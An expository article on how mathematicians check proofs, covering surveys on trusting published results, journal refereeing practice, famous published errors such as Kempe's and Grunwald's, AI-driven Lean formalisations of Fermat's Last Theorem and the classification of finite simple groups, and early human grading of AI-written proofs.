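Graders also use the text to judge what the student understands. Davies and colleagues report that R. C. Moore's 2016 study, *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, found that professors often talked about students' understanding and proof-writing skill while grading, as well as about the text itself. In their own study, one of the nine mathematicians was not bothered by a jump from "n² is even" to "n is even", because she thought nobody would write it without understanding it.

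She may well have been right about most students, but a student could also have memorised the jump, copied it from a textbook or reached it from a false principle.

These comments came from nine people discussing short proofs, and some described what they would do in a hypothetical course. They show what graders may take into account, but not how much each factor usually affects a mark.

### Relying on other people's checking

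Mathematicians also have to decide whether to use results they have not checked. In the survey of 118 American mathematicians that also asked about skimming, 72 per cent agreed that it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof was correct because a journal had published it. Weber and colleagues argue that some mathematicians become highly confident of a claim by relying on authority, and that mathematicians are sometimes not fully convinced by a proof they have read.

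Dreher and Heinze (2018), in *Mathematicians’ criteria for accepting theorems and proofs*, question how far the American result applies to senior mathematicians, because full professors made up only a small share of the American sample and more than half of the participants had never refereed a paper. They therefore surveyed 243 people who had attended workshops at Oberwolfach, a prestigious mathematical research institute in Germany. At least 114 were full professors, and at least 191 had refereed three or more times.

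The participants rated how far they agreed with statements of the form "In my mathematical work I assume that a mathematical theorem is valid, if...". They agreed most strongly with the statement that they had checked the proof step by step. They agreed moderately with the other reasons, which were that they had partly checked the result, that enough other mathematicians had checked it, or that a refereed journal had published it, which received the least agreement. Partial checks included being convinced that the main ideas were correct and seeing that the theorem held in every example they knew.

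Participants strongly agreed that checking a proof step by step is a good reason to accept a theorem, but this does not show that mathematicians usually check proofs that way. Someone who rarely does so could still agree. Dreher and Heinze also warn that participants may have given the answers they thought mathematicians ought to give.

Dreher and Heinze divided the participants into three groups by their answers. A minority disagreed with every reason for accepting a proof except checking it step by step themselves. Of the other two groups, which were almost equal in size, one relied more on its own partial checks and the other more on journals. A mathematician in the last group may therefore use a theorem without having an opinion on whether its published proof has gaps.

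Full professors relied less than postdocs on journals (by about 0.7 standard deviations) and on checks by other mathematicians (by about 0.5). Experience may have made the professors more cautious, but they also belong to an older generation, and a single survey cannot separate the two effects. People who had refereed at least three times also relied less on journals than those who had never refereed, by about one standard deviation. Seeing how refereeing works may make mathematicians trust it less, but only seven participants said they had never refereed a paper.

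## Refereeing: how research papers are checked

Before a mathematics journal publishes a paper, an editor asks an expert in the subject, called a referee, whether it is correct and worth publishing. The proofs that referees read are usually much longer than those in the think-aloud and eye-tracking studies. Researchers have studied refereeing mostly by asking people about it.

*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) reports interviews with 87 journal editors and 8 employees of publishers. Greiffenhagen also collected 100 technical reports, in which referees comment on whether a paper is correct. The interviews rely on people's descriptions of their own habits, which the eye-tracking studies gave some reason to doubt. The technical reports, however, are what referees sent to editors. Most of the journals the editors discussed were highly ranked, so the study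 is less informative about other journals.

### What editors expect

Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, sent a short questionnaire to 27 editors and received 13 replies. Of the eleven editors who answered a question about checking, six thought a referee should check all the proofs in detail, and five thought checking some was enough. One of the six added that, realistically, they were happy to find a referee who checked some. On average, the editors estimated that 52 per cent of referees do a good job of checking correctness. This estimate is rough, because it comes from a few people and an editor who has not checked a paper cannot easily tell how well the referee did.

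Weber and Mejia-Ramos asked 54 mathematicians how they referee papers. Greiffenhagen reports that the mathematicians also gave mixed answers about whether they check every detail and whether they trust certain authors.

At the most prestigious journals, editors ask senior experts for "quick opinions" on whether a result is important before anyone checks the proof, according to Greiffenhagen's *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness*. If the opinions are favourable, the editor looks for someone to check the details, often a younger mathematician. One editor preferred younger referees because older ones who can see how to prove a lemma tend not to read the proof in the paper. Those referees may be right that the lemma is true, but they have checked their own proof and could miss an error in the author's.

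Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that refereeing a paper takes them eight to ten hours on average, compared with two to six hours reported in other disciplines. Some had spent 50 hours on one paper, and one had done nothing else for about six weeks. Even ten hours is not long for a research paper. Ten hours on a 34-page paper is about 18 minutes a page, and the mathematicians in Weber's study spent up to 20 minutes on a single short argument.

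Referees' reports show how much their checking varies. Some referees certify that everything is correct. Others say only that they found no mistakes, or that they did not check everything but were "quite comfortable with the overall structure of the arguments". Some comment on only the first half of the paper. An editor who has already held a paper for months may reluctantly publish it on the basis of such comments. Geist and colleagues point out that readers of the journal cannot tell how thoroughly the referee checked a paper.

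All of Greiffenhagen's interviewees held the author primarily responsible for correctness. One said the author was 100 per cent responsible and the referee 85 per cent. But a few had met younger mathematicians who were not fully convinced by their own results and hoped the referee would catch any mistakes. A mathematician quoted by Geist and colleagues said that when a famous author's 50-page paper arrives and time is short, a referee tends to believe it and think that any mistake is the author's responsibility. If the author and the referee rely on each other to check the same step, neither may work through it, and the paper could be published with what Fallis calls a universally untraversed gap.

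### Where referees look

Many of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that they do not read a paper line by line. They first look for the main steps that lead to the theorem. One described sorting these into steps that known techniques could plausibly handle and steps that he or she would have no idea how to do. This person never checked some steps of the first kind and spent a long time on the second, trying to find out what was new.

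An expert has often tried to solve the problem before and so knows where the difficulty must be. One interviewee would open a 70-page paper at page 37, because "I know that this is where the action has to be". If everyone else who tried a problem got stuck at the same obstacle, a correct proof must contain a way past it, and a referee can look for that first.

Referees also slow down when something looks suspicious, such as a theorem that seems too strong, techniques that seem too weak to prove it, or a small lemma that doesn't fit with what the referee knows. A referee who remembers a counterexample will know that the proof is wrong without reading it. *How to referee a math paper* advises referees to make up their own examples, which it describes as a better way to find mistakes in a theorem than reading its proof carefully. A sudden change in the level of detail can also be suspicious,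 and one of Greiffenhagen's interviewees would want every word checked there.

The remaining parts of a paper get much less attention. One referee read the first part of a 34-page paper very carefully and "simply believed the second part because it was very plausible". This is a reasonable use of limited time, but it makes false steps that look routine more likely to survive, and those steps probably looked routine to the author too.

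Line Edslev Andersen heard much the same from seven mathematicians. In Greiffenhagen's summary, they compared a paper's results with what they already knew, and typically checked in detail only those that looked surprising or suspicious. Andersen was particularly interested in the gaps that authors leave on purpose, and concludes that refereeing limits how many gaps of certain kinds reach print. Referees who work this way will let a gap pass if they can see roughly how to fill it, and object if they can't. They will therefore tend to catch gaps that are hard to fill, but won't notice when an author never worked out an easy step.

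These descriptions are hard to reconcile with Inglis and Alcock's eye-tracking study, in which ten mathematicians read research papers mostly from beginning to end. Perhaps mathematicians read differently when they referee for a journal. The ten in the study may also not have known which parts would be difficult.

### Why referees report gaps more often than errors

According to Greiffenhagen's interviewees, referees rarely find a mistake that invalidates a result. They much more often complain that a proof lacks detail or that they cannot follow a step. One reason is that authors have already removed the errors they could see. Another is that errors are harder to demonstrate than gaps, because the referee has to know that a step fails, for instance by finding a counterexample, rather than just say that they cannot see why it holds.

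A referee who reports a gap may have found a serious problem or a badly written paragraph, or may lack some knowledge the proof assumes, and often can't tell which. One referee wrote that a proof had a gap and "I don't know how serious it is." Another warned that a main result would fail if the authors could not justify a particular step. A third, reading a revised version, could no longer see why they had objected to a step, because it now seemed straightforward.

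Authors usually respond by writing out the missing steps. If they already had the argument in mind (an enthymematic gap), this may take only an afternoon. Sometimes it takes much longer, or the new argument forces changes elsewhere in the paper and creates another gap. After two or three rounds, referees begin to lose patience. An editor told one referee that it was "three strikes and the author's out". Authors who cannot fill a gap may withdraw the paper.

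A referee's question can show whether an author is able to justify a step, but it is less useful for showing whether the author could have done so before being asked. An author who had only guessed might find a proof that week and send it in as though it had been obvious. The revised paper would still prove the theorem, but the referee would have no way of knowing that the author had originally guessed.

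None of the interviewees thought that authors deliberately used gaps to hide steps they were unsure of. Many gaps are there because readers want them, and authors may cut a page of calculation to "it follows that" before publication. One referee complained that a paper was too long. Its authors had explained many of the methods elsewhere, and the referee thought they could shorten it without losing rigour. *Mathematicians Writing for Mathematicians* (Andersen, Johansen and Sørensen, 2021) draws on interviews with a PhD student and his supervisor, who had spent two years revising the student's very detailed first draft, largely to suit its intended readers.

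### The question that Wiles could not answer

The best-known example of a referee's question exposing a real flaw is Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, announced in 1993. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Greiffenhagen, drawing on Simon Singh's book about the theorem, describes how two referees spent a whole summer trying to understand the proof and emailed Wiles questions every day.

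Whenever Nick Katz, one of the referees, could not follow a step, he asked Wiles to explain it. Wiles could easily justify most of these steps, so they were not real gaps. Then Katz asked about a step that Wiles could not justify. It first looked like another minor difficulty but turned out to be a fundamental flaw.

Katz had already heard Wiles present the argument in a course of lectures without noticing the problem. He was just as expert then, but a listener has to keep up with the speaker, while a referee can stay on one line until it makes sense. Katz could find the problem as a referee without knowing that the step was wrong, as long as he refused to go on until he understood it and Wiles answered his questions.

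Wiles repaired his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994 with the help of his former student Richard Taylor. Until then he had not proved the theorem, although it was true and most of his argument was sound.

The conditions for refereeing were very good in this case. Two experts had a whole summer, a famous problem to keep them interested, and an author who answered their questions every day. A referee who spends ten hours on an ordinary paper could easily accept a similar step as plausible.

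### When neither side can convince the other

Occasionally an author is sure that a proof is complete but cannot explain a step to the referee's satisfaction, and the referee cannot find a counterexample or a definite error. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees had spent several weeks checking a paper with a colleague. They did not believe it was correct but could not find a mistake, and the matter was still open at the time of the interview. Another editor kept asking for quick opinions on a paper and got no replies. Eventually someone at a party explained that experts in the area doubted the result but had not yet found the mistake.

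A much more public example is Shinichi Mochizuki's work on the abc conjecture, which concerns how the prime factors of two whole numbers are related to those of their sum. Mochizuki posted his papers in 2012, and many mathematicians found them nearly impossible to read. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix wrote notes arguing that the papers did not contain a proof. A peer-reviewed journal whose chief editor was Mochizuki published the papers in 2021, but the dispute continued. Greiffenhagen reports that some mathematicians believed the proof, others thought it was flawed, and many suspended judgement.

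In such a dispute, an unexplained step is a good enough reason to reject the paper if the author has to convince the referee, but not if the referee has to refute the author. Journals mostly expect the author to convince the referee. Geist and colleagues describe rejection as the default, because a referee has to argue for accepting a paper. This protects the journal, but rejecting a paper over an unexplained step doesn't settle whether its theorem is true.

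### One referee or several

Most mathematics journals ask only one referee to check a paper. The editors Greiffenhagen interviewed said that checking a paper takes too much effort to do twice, and that some experts already get more than their fair share of papers to referee. Journals usually ask for two or more reports only when a result is especially important or a paper combines methods from different fields.

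A second referee would probably help. Suppose that the editors' estimate is right, and each referee has a 52 per cent chance of checking a paper well. If two referees work independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.48² ≈ 0.77,

or 77 per cent. The improvement would cost another ten hours of an expert's time for every paper, and it would be smaller if each referee relaxed because somebody else was checking too.

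Andersen nevertheless argues that one referee is enough to assess a proof, given how mathematicians referee and how they work in general. This seems more plausible if the referee's check is only the first of several. In *The role of testimony in mathematics*, Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen observe that many mathematicians want several experts to have checked a proof before they rely on it without checking it themselves. Each expert who finds no errors makes it less likely that the proof contains substantial ones. So even if one report is enough for a journal to publish a theorem, a cautious mathematician may want more checks before building on it.

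It is difficult to find out how often two referees would agree, because most papers have only one. Geist and colleagues therefore looked at conferences, which use several referees per paper. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (F − E)/(1 − E),

where F is how often two referees agree and E is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. It was 0.78 for one mathematics conference and between 0.20 and 0.56 for seven in theoretical computer science, where results are also mostly theorems. The average for two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences was only 0.13. To give a sense of scale, if referees accepted half of all papers, a kappa of 0.78 would mean that two of them agreed 89 per cent of the time, and 0.13 would mean about 57 per cent.

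Geist and colleagues think this may indicate that refereeing is more objective in mathematical fields, though they do not claim to have proved it. The figures are weak evidence about the checking of proofs, because referees also judge whether a paper is interesting. Two referees with the same taste would agree perfectly even if both skipped the proofs, and kappa could be close to zero for referees who found every error but disagreed about which theorems matter. Some of the computer science referees also had only three or four weeks, and could say that they had not checked the details.

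### What the system relies on besides reading

Referees do not read everything closely, so they need other reasons to believe the rest, such as the author's reputation. Most mathematics journals tell referees who wrote the paper, and if the name were withheld, referees could often guess it or find the paper online. An editor told Geist and colleagues that "almost nothing needs be checked" in some situations, such as when the author is well known, but insisted on a full check of good results by less familiar authors.

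Greiffenhagen's interviewees trusted an author mainly in fields where that author had a good record, and looked more carefully when the author moved into a new one. They also knew of authors who made mistakes all the time. A good record is evidence because other people have used and tested the author's earlier work. It helps least when a very good mathematician gives a subtly wrong proof of something that everyone expects to be true. One editor described this as the more difficult situation. A new PhD has no record, so their paper gets a stricter reading.

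Referees also rely on being able to ask the author questions. Katz could settle most of his doubts with an email, and would have needed far longer to reconstruct every missing argument alone. Some editors let a referee who is close to the author check correctness, which they regard as objective, but would not ask that referee to judge the paper's importance.

After publication, the people who use a result continue to check it, and they are often the ones who find any mistakes. Applying a lemma to a new problem tests it in a way the referee may not have considered. For this reason, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, will not pay until at least two years after publication, and only if mathematicians generally accept the solution. But if nobody uses a paper, the referee may be the last or only person to check it.

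### AI-written submissions

Editors were already complaining about "too many papers, not enough referees" when Greiffenhagen interviewed them, and AI has since made papers faster to write. Craven (2026), in *Where will all the papers go?*, imagines a mathematician who writes every line of a proof herself but uses a language model to search the literature, look for counterexamples and speed up a program. She finishes in half the time. If everyone worked like this and refereeing still took ten hours a paper, referees would have twice as much work, even if AI wrote none of the papers. Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *A new type of paper mill*, warns of a worse scenario in which one program mass-produces research questions, others try to answer them, and the small proportion of successes become papers.

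Mathematicians post papers on the website arXiv before journals have refereed them. The site received more than 30,000 submissions in March 2026, more than double the figure for 2020, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. This total includes physics and computer science, and submissions were already rising before language models were common, so it is only indirect evidence about the work of mathematics referees.

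In 2026, arXiv began to penalise authors who submit AI output they have not checked. CERN Courier (2026) reports that they risk a year's suspension if there is "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist or instructions the model left in the text. After the suspension, arXiv will accept an author's papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them. The Next Web adds that a section chair must confirm each penalty and that authors can appeal. Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* that by November arXiv had also decided to limit how many papers one person can submit.

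These rules deal with carelessness and volume. A paper with real references and tidy prose could contain a false lemma without breaking any of them. Requiring suspended authors to publish elsewhere first also moves some of the checking from arXiv's volunteer moderators to referees.

AI can also reduce referees' work. In the Proofs and Prompts post *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich reports that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, which sometimes catches serious mistakes. The post compares arXiv papers from before August 2026 with papers from August and September, sorted by whether a search for counterexamples found a problem.

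| Result of the search | Before August 2026 (656 papers) | August to September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 36% | 61% |
| A literal gap, but the intention is clear | 28% | 22% |
| An error with a simple repair | 30% | 16% |
| A central claim needs reworking | 6% | 1% |

The last row represents only two of the 137 newer papers, but at the earlier rate there would have been about eight. The improvement could be because more authors are using AI to check their drafts, though the newer papers might also differ in subject or length. A search for counterexamples can only find false statements, so it would miss a true lemma with a bad proof.

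Mathematicians disagree about how journals should respond to AI. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals to require detailed statements of how authors used AI. Now that AI can solve many research problems, Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, asks them to decide which kinds of work they want to encourage and to reward that work. Goldman (2026), in *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?*, says mathematicians no longer need journals. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, proposes a website where mathematicians would openly discuss, correct and eventually validate AI-generated results.

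Trombetti asks who contributed what when someone gets a proof from an AI system after hundreds of prompts. A referee needs to know this because a person who submits a paper without understanding a step may have to pass the referee's question about it to the AI system and send back its answer. The referee must then check that answer too.

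## Published errors and computer-checked proofs: what turned out to be in the gaps

Referees let many steps pass because they look routine, and some turn out to be wrong. Mathematicians have often found such mistakes only years later, when they needed the result for something else. More recently, they have also found mistakes by rewriting proofs for proof assistants such as Lean, which requires them to fill every gap. A mistake in a proof does not always make the theorem false, so it matters what happened to each theorem afterwards.

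### Kempe's two swaps

The four-colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries with a common border always differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. He took out one country, coloured the rest of the map, and tried to put the country back. The hard case is a country whose five neighbours already use all four colours. Suppose the neighbours are, in order around the country, blue, red, blue, green and yellow. Kempe's method then goes roughly as follows.

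1. Start at the red neighbour and find every country connected to it through red and green countries alone. If the green neighbour is not among them, swap red and green in all of them. The red neighbour turns green, which frees red.
2. If the green neighbour is among them, try the same with red and yellow.
3. If that fails too, one chain of countries joins the red neighbour to the green one, and another joins it to the yellow one. The red–green chain walls off the blue neighbour that lies between red and green. Swapping blue and yellow, starting from that neighbour, therefore turns it yellow without changing the yellow neighbour.
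4. The red–yellow chain walls off the other blue neighbour, so swapping blue and green from there turns it green without changing the green neighbour.
5. No neighbour is blue any more, so the missing country can be blue.

Steps 3 and 4 are each correct on their own. The gap is the unstated assumption that the second swap is still safe after the first. The two chains can cross at a red country, and the first swap may then turn part of the red–yellow chain blue. This breaks the chain, so the second swap can pass through it and turn the green neighbour blue.

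Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem may have lasted eleven years because a reader who tested each colour swap separately would have found nothing wrong. In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map on which Kempe's method fails. Four colours are enough for Heawood's map too, so it refuted the proof but not the theorem. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer. Their proof also had gaps, according to Grayson (2018), and a version checked in Coq followed in 2005.

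### Gaps that experts could not quickly fill

Dehn's lemma says that if a disc in three-dimensional space passes through itself, but not near its edge, then some other disc has the same edge and does not pass through itself. Max Dehn published a proof in 1910 that removed the crossings by cutting the disc and gluing it back together. Hellmuth Kneser found in 1929 that this does not always work. The lemma is true, and Christos Papakyriakopoulos gave the first correct proof in 1956, using a new method.

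Spencer Bloch's 1986 paper on algebraic cycles contained an incorrect proof of a lemma, and replacing it took thirty pages of difficult argument. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal for work in the same area, found a similar problem in one of his own papers, from 1993. A reader commenting on Cook's *Proofs of false statements* quotes Voevodsky's account that the proof of a key lemma was mistaken and the lemma "could not be salvaged".

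Another of Voevodsky's results, which he and Mikhail Kapranov announced in 1990, was false. In 1998 Carlos Simpson published a paper indicating that it might contain a mistake. According to Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be*, Voevodsky went through the details for years and remained convinced that the result was right. He confirmed the error only in 2013. Bernstein's *Proof errors* quotes Voevodsky's explanation for such cases, which is that people hardly ever check a difficult technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. Greiffenhagen's referees described similar habits.

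A second proof does not always help. Wilhelm Grunwald published a theorem in 1933 that was false, and George Whaples later published another incorrect proof of it. One consequence of the theorem would be that a whole number which has the same remainder as some nth power on division by p, for all but finitely many primes p, must itself be an nth power. The number 16 is a counterexample for n = 8, because

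x⁸ − 16 = (x² − 2)(x² + 2)(x² − 2x + 2)(x² + 2x + 2).

The number 16 is not an eighth power, since it lies between 1⁸ = 1 and 2⁸ = 256, but it has the same remainder as an eighth power when divided by any odd prime p. The proof factors x⁸ − 16 as (x² − 2)(x² + 2)((x + 1)² + 1)((x − 1)² + 1). At least one of 2, −1 and −2 has the same remainder as a square, because if neither 2 nor −1 does, their product −2 must. So p divides one of the four factors for some integer x, and x⁸ and 16 then have the same remainder. Shianghao Wang found a counterexample to Grunwald's theorem in 1948 and published a corrected version with some exceptions in 1950.

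When a proof fails, sometimes nobody knows whether the theorem is true. Bernstein lists a theorem published in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious journals. Its author retracted it eight years later and wrote, "We do not know if Theorem A is true".

| Claim | Published | Flaw found | What happened to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem (Kempe) | 1879 | 1890 | True, proved in 1976 |
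| Dehn's lemma | 1910 | 1929 | True, proved in 1956 |
| Grunwald's theorem | 1933 | 1948 | False, but true with some exceptions |
| Roos's theorem on inverse limits | 1961 | 2002 | False as stated |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem | 1990 | 1998, confirmed in 2013 | False |
| Theorem A in the *Annals* | 1999 | 2007 | Unknown when the author retracted it |

### How often published proofs are wrong

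These cases are famous partly because they are unusual, so they are weak evidence about ordinary papers. The best-known estimate of the error rate in ordinary papers comes from *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (Lamport, 2022). Lamport, a computer scientist, went through the 84 reviews that the algebraist George Bergman, an unusually careful reader, had written for *Mathematical Reviews*. Lamport judged that 28 of the 84 papers contained a serious error, meaning an incorrect statement that the author had believed. In 11 of these, a result was wrong as well as its proof.

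People sometimes misquote this estimate. Lamport himself said in talks that about a third of published papers contain incorrect theorems, then corrected this in *Errors in Proofs* (2019). In Bergman's reviews, a third of the papers had an incorrect proof or theorem, but only 13 per cent had an incorrect result.

Even the corrected figures are weak, because they depend on one reviewer in one field, ring theory, and because Lamport had to guess from the reviews what each author had believed. Even if the 84 papers had been a random sample, the true share with errors could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 44 per cent. Bergman may also have missed some errors, which would make the real rate higher.

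The Proofs and Prompts search for counterexamples found errors in 36 per cent of the older arXiv papers, a share similar to Lamport's. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because most of those errors were simple to repair and Lamport did not count mistakes that were easy to correct. Still, both findings suggest that errors are common and that most of them do not invalidate the main result.

Gwern's *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* similarly concludes from anecdotes that flawed proofs of true claims seem much more common than false claims. Aaronson's *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers* describes four substantive errors in his published work, none of which affected a paper's main message. Bergman's reviews are less reassuring, because 11 of the 28 flawed papers (39 per cent) had an incorrect result.

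Errors also spread from one paper to another. Eight of the first 51 papers Bergman reviewed had incorrect results, and two of those eight relied on other papers in which Bergman had found mistakes. Brent's *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) describes another mistake in a refereed journal that led at least one later author to make further errors.

### From pages to code

Formalising a proof means writing down steps that readers supply without noticing. The proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem, for example, begins by choosing a line and a point not on it that are as close together as possible. This choice can be made because there are only finitely many pairs to choose from, and at least one. In Lean, both facts need a proof.

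Formalising a large proof so that a computer can check it used to take years. Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that formalising his proof took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of code. In 2026, AI systems began to formalise much larger proofs in days.

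The largest computer-checked proof is that of the classification of finite simple groups. According to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by the AI company Axiom, the original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents that turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean code in 24 days. That is about 2,900 lines of code per page, or about 70 per line of text if a printed page has 40 lines.

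The ratio for Fermat's Last Theorem depends on which pages are counted. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that its model Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. Wiles's proof has 129 pages, which gives about 100,000 lines per page, but most of the code is for earlier mathematics that Wiles could cite. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post by the number theorist Kevin Buzzard, describes the source as thousands of pages of literature. If it was 4,000 pages, for example, the ratio would be about 3,300 lines per page, close to the figure for the classification.

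Only some of this expansion is reasoning that the author left out. AI systems tend to write more code than necessary. According to Hales, when people pruned the code for a theorem about sphere packing in 24 dimensions, it shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. The ratio also includes definitions and facts that every reader already knows but that must be written out for a proof assistant, so it doesn't measure how much the author failed to think through.

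### What formalisation exposed

In 2020 Peter Scholze asked for volunteers to formalise a theorem from his work with Dustin Clausen, because he was not completely sure of the proof and doubted that others had checked it closely. The resulting project, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, finished in 2022 and found only small imprecisions. But Sébastien Gouëzel found a real gap when he formalised Vladimir Shchur's published proof of a bound in hyperbolic geometry. They repaired the proof together, and the theorem still holds.

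Hales and his colleagues corrected errors in the original proof of the Kepler conjecture and reorganised it while formalising it. The formal proof established the theorem, but it therefore did not show that every line of the original text was right.

Buzzard had begun formalising a modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before Claude produced its formalisation. In 2024 he reported that a lemma in a 1976 paper by Norbert Roby, part of the background to the proof, seemed to be false. Experts soon found another way to get what they needed. Bernstein notes that a 1978 book on the same topic also had errors. In *Formalizing Fermat*, Buzzard (2025) described this kind of discovery as an unexpected consequence of the project. Claude's formalisation used a 1995 exposition, and Buzzard thinks the formalisation faithfully follows the early literature and adds nothing mathematically.

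The classification had more problems. Most were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing hypotheses, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy deviations from the published proof. Bernstein says the accompanying paper gives counterexamples to more than 30 published claims. Even if each of the 34 deviations concerned a different article, they would affect less than 7 per cent of the roughly 500 in the proof. This is well below Lamport's third, perhaps because group theorists had already been correcting the proof for decades.

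The most serious problem was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the unbalanced group theorem. Cook explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) that this technical result helps to show that no group is missing from the list. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), Walter relied on a closure claim, meaning that some operation never leads outside a given collection. The claim stood for forty years, although it fails for PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements, which is tiny compared with many of the groups in the classification.

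Axiom and the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon repaired the argument by proving a new theorem that builds on Solomon's work from 1976. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell had expected experts to be able to fix mistakes in the classification without significant new mathematics. The repair mostly supports that expectation, though people may disagree about whether a new theorem built on fifty-year-old theory counts as significant.

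An earlier gap in the classification of finite simple groups was much harder to fill. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, because he had been misinformed about one case, the quasithin groups. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled this gap in 2004 with a 1,221-page proof.

| Theorem | What people found while formalising it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | Gaps | Filled them |
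| Odd order theorem | Gaps | Filled them |
| Kepler conjecture | Errors in the original proof | Corrected and reorganised the proof |
| Shchur's bound | A gap in the main argument | Found a new argument |
| Scholze and Clausen's theorem | Small imprecisions | Made small corrections |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | An apparently false lemma in the background | Used another route |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 34 noteworthy deviations | Made many repairs and proved one new theorem |

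All seven theorems held up, but seven is a small sample. If each had had a 35 per cent chance of failing, all seven would still have held up about one time in twenty (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05).

At least one less famous result has turned out to be false. *Maestro* (2026) describes an AI system that disproved 22 statements in five collections of Lean problems. Most were wrong because of mistakes in translating them into Lean. In one case, someone had written f(1/2) as "f 1/2", which in Lean means f(1)/2. But one statement was already wrong in the research paper it came from.

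### A formal proof can differ from the text

A computer-checked proof establishes its theorem, but it may differ from the published proof. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of Claude's proof with the papers behind it. The audit did not establish any mathematical errors in either, but many intermediate statements differed. Some of the Lean versions covered only the special curves that the proof needs. Such a formalisation would not reveal that a paper's lemma was false in general if it was true for those curves. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue more generally that successful Lean code does not show that the written argument it came from is correct.

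A gap can also remain for a while as an extra assumption in the code. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) reports that an AI model spent eight days formalising the paper, and found and repaired gaps that several AI reviews had missed. A comparison with the manuscript then showed that two branches of the main theorem in Lean still relied on hypotheses that did not follow from those in the paper, and removing them took further work.

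Proof-checking software can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. It exploited a mistake in Lean's kernel, the part that checks each step. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the developers had a fix within an hour of the bug report. The false proof also passed an older version of an independent checker, but only because that version had a separate bug. Bugs like these are rare, and an up-to-date second checker is a good defence against them.

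### How much trust the record supports

People mostly formalise important theorems, which mathematicians have already scrutinised unusually closely by lecturing on them, reproving them and using them for decades. Cook quotes the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's description of most papers as leaves that nobody reads or uses to prove anything else. Mistakes in such papers are less likely to be found. People are also unlikely to spend years formalising a proof they expect to fail.

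Xena's *The Annals Challenge* describes how Buzzard's team has written Lean statements of 50 theorems from the *Annals*, covering about a fifth of its papers since 2020. If AI systems tried to prove all 50, the results from this broader sample would be better evidence about recent work in top journals, though still not about average papers.

The survival of a theorem is also weaker evidence about the gaps in its proof than it seems, because mathematicians usually have reasons to believe a statement before they prove it, such as examples or its fit with other results. Suppose they are right about 90 per cent of the statements they set out to prove. Then 90 per cent of their theorems would be true even if every proof were worthless. Kempe, for example, was right that four colours are enough, but his proof did not establish it.

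The record supports trusting well-used theorems and expecting experts to be able to repair most of the mistakes in their proofs. It gives much less reason to trust a particular unexplained step in a paper that few people have read. A successful repair is also not good evidence that the author knew how to fill the gap. Anyone who accepted Walter's closure claim as routine was right to believe the unbalanced group theorem, even though Walter had not proved it.

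## How human graders have judged AI-written proofs

Most early tests of AI systems in mathematics marked only the final answer, because a computer can compare two numbers, while someone has to read a proof. However, a correct answer is weak evidence of correct reasoning. For example, crossing out both 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method.

In 2025 several groups had people mark whole AI-written proofs. Ivo Petrov and colleagues, in *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), tested 11 models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a high-school contest that requires detailed proofs, and found substantial limitations. Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues collected more than 5,000 AI-written proofs with human verdicts in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025). *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's IMO-Bench, which tests models on problems like those of the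 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). For most models, a correct short answer did not necessarily mean correct reasoning.

Those scores are now out of date. According to the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO under a strict marking rule, which gave a proof 7 points if it was complete and 0 if it left any essential step unproved. A different AI model audited each proof, and three former IMO medalists reviewed the audits.

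### When AI models do the marking

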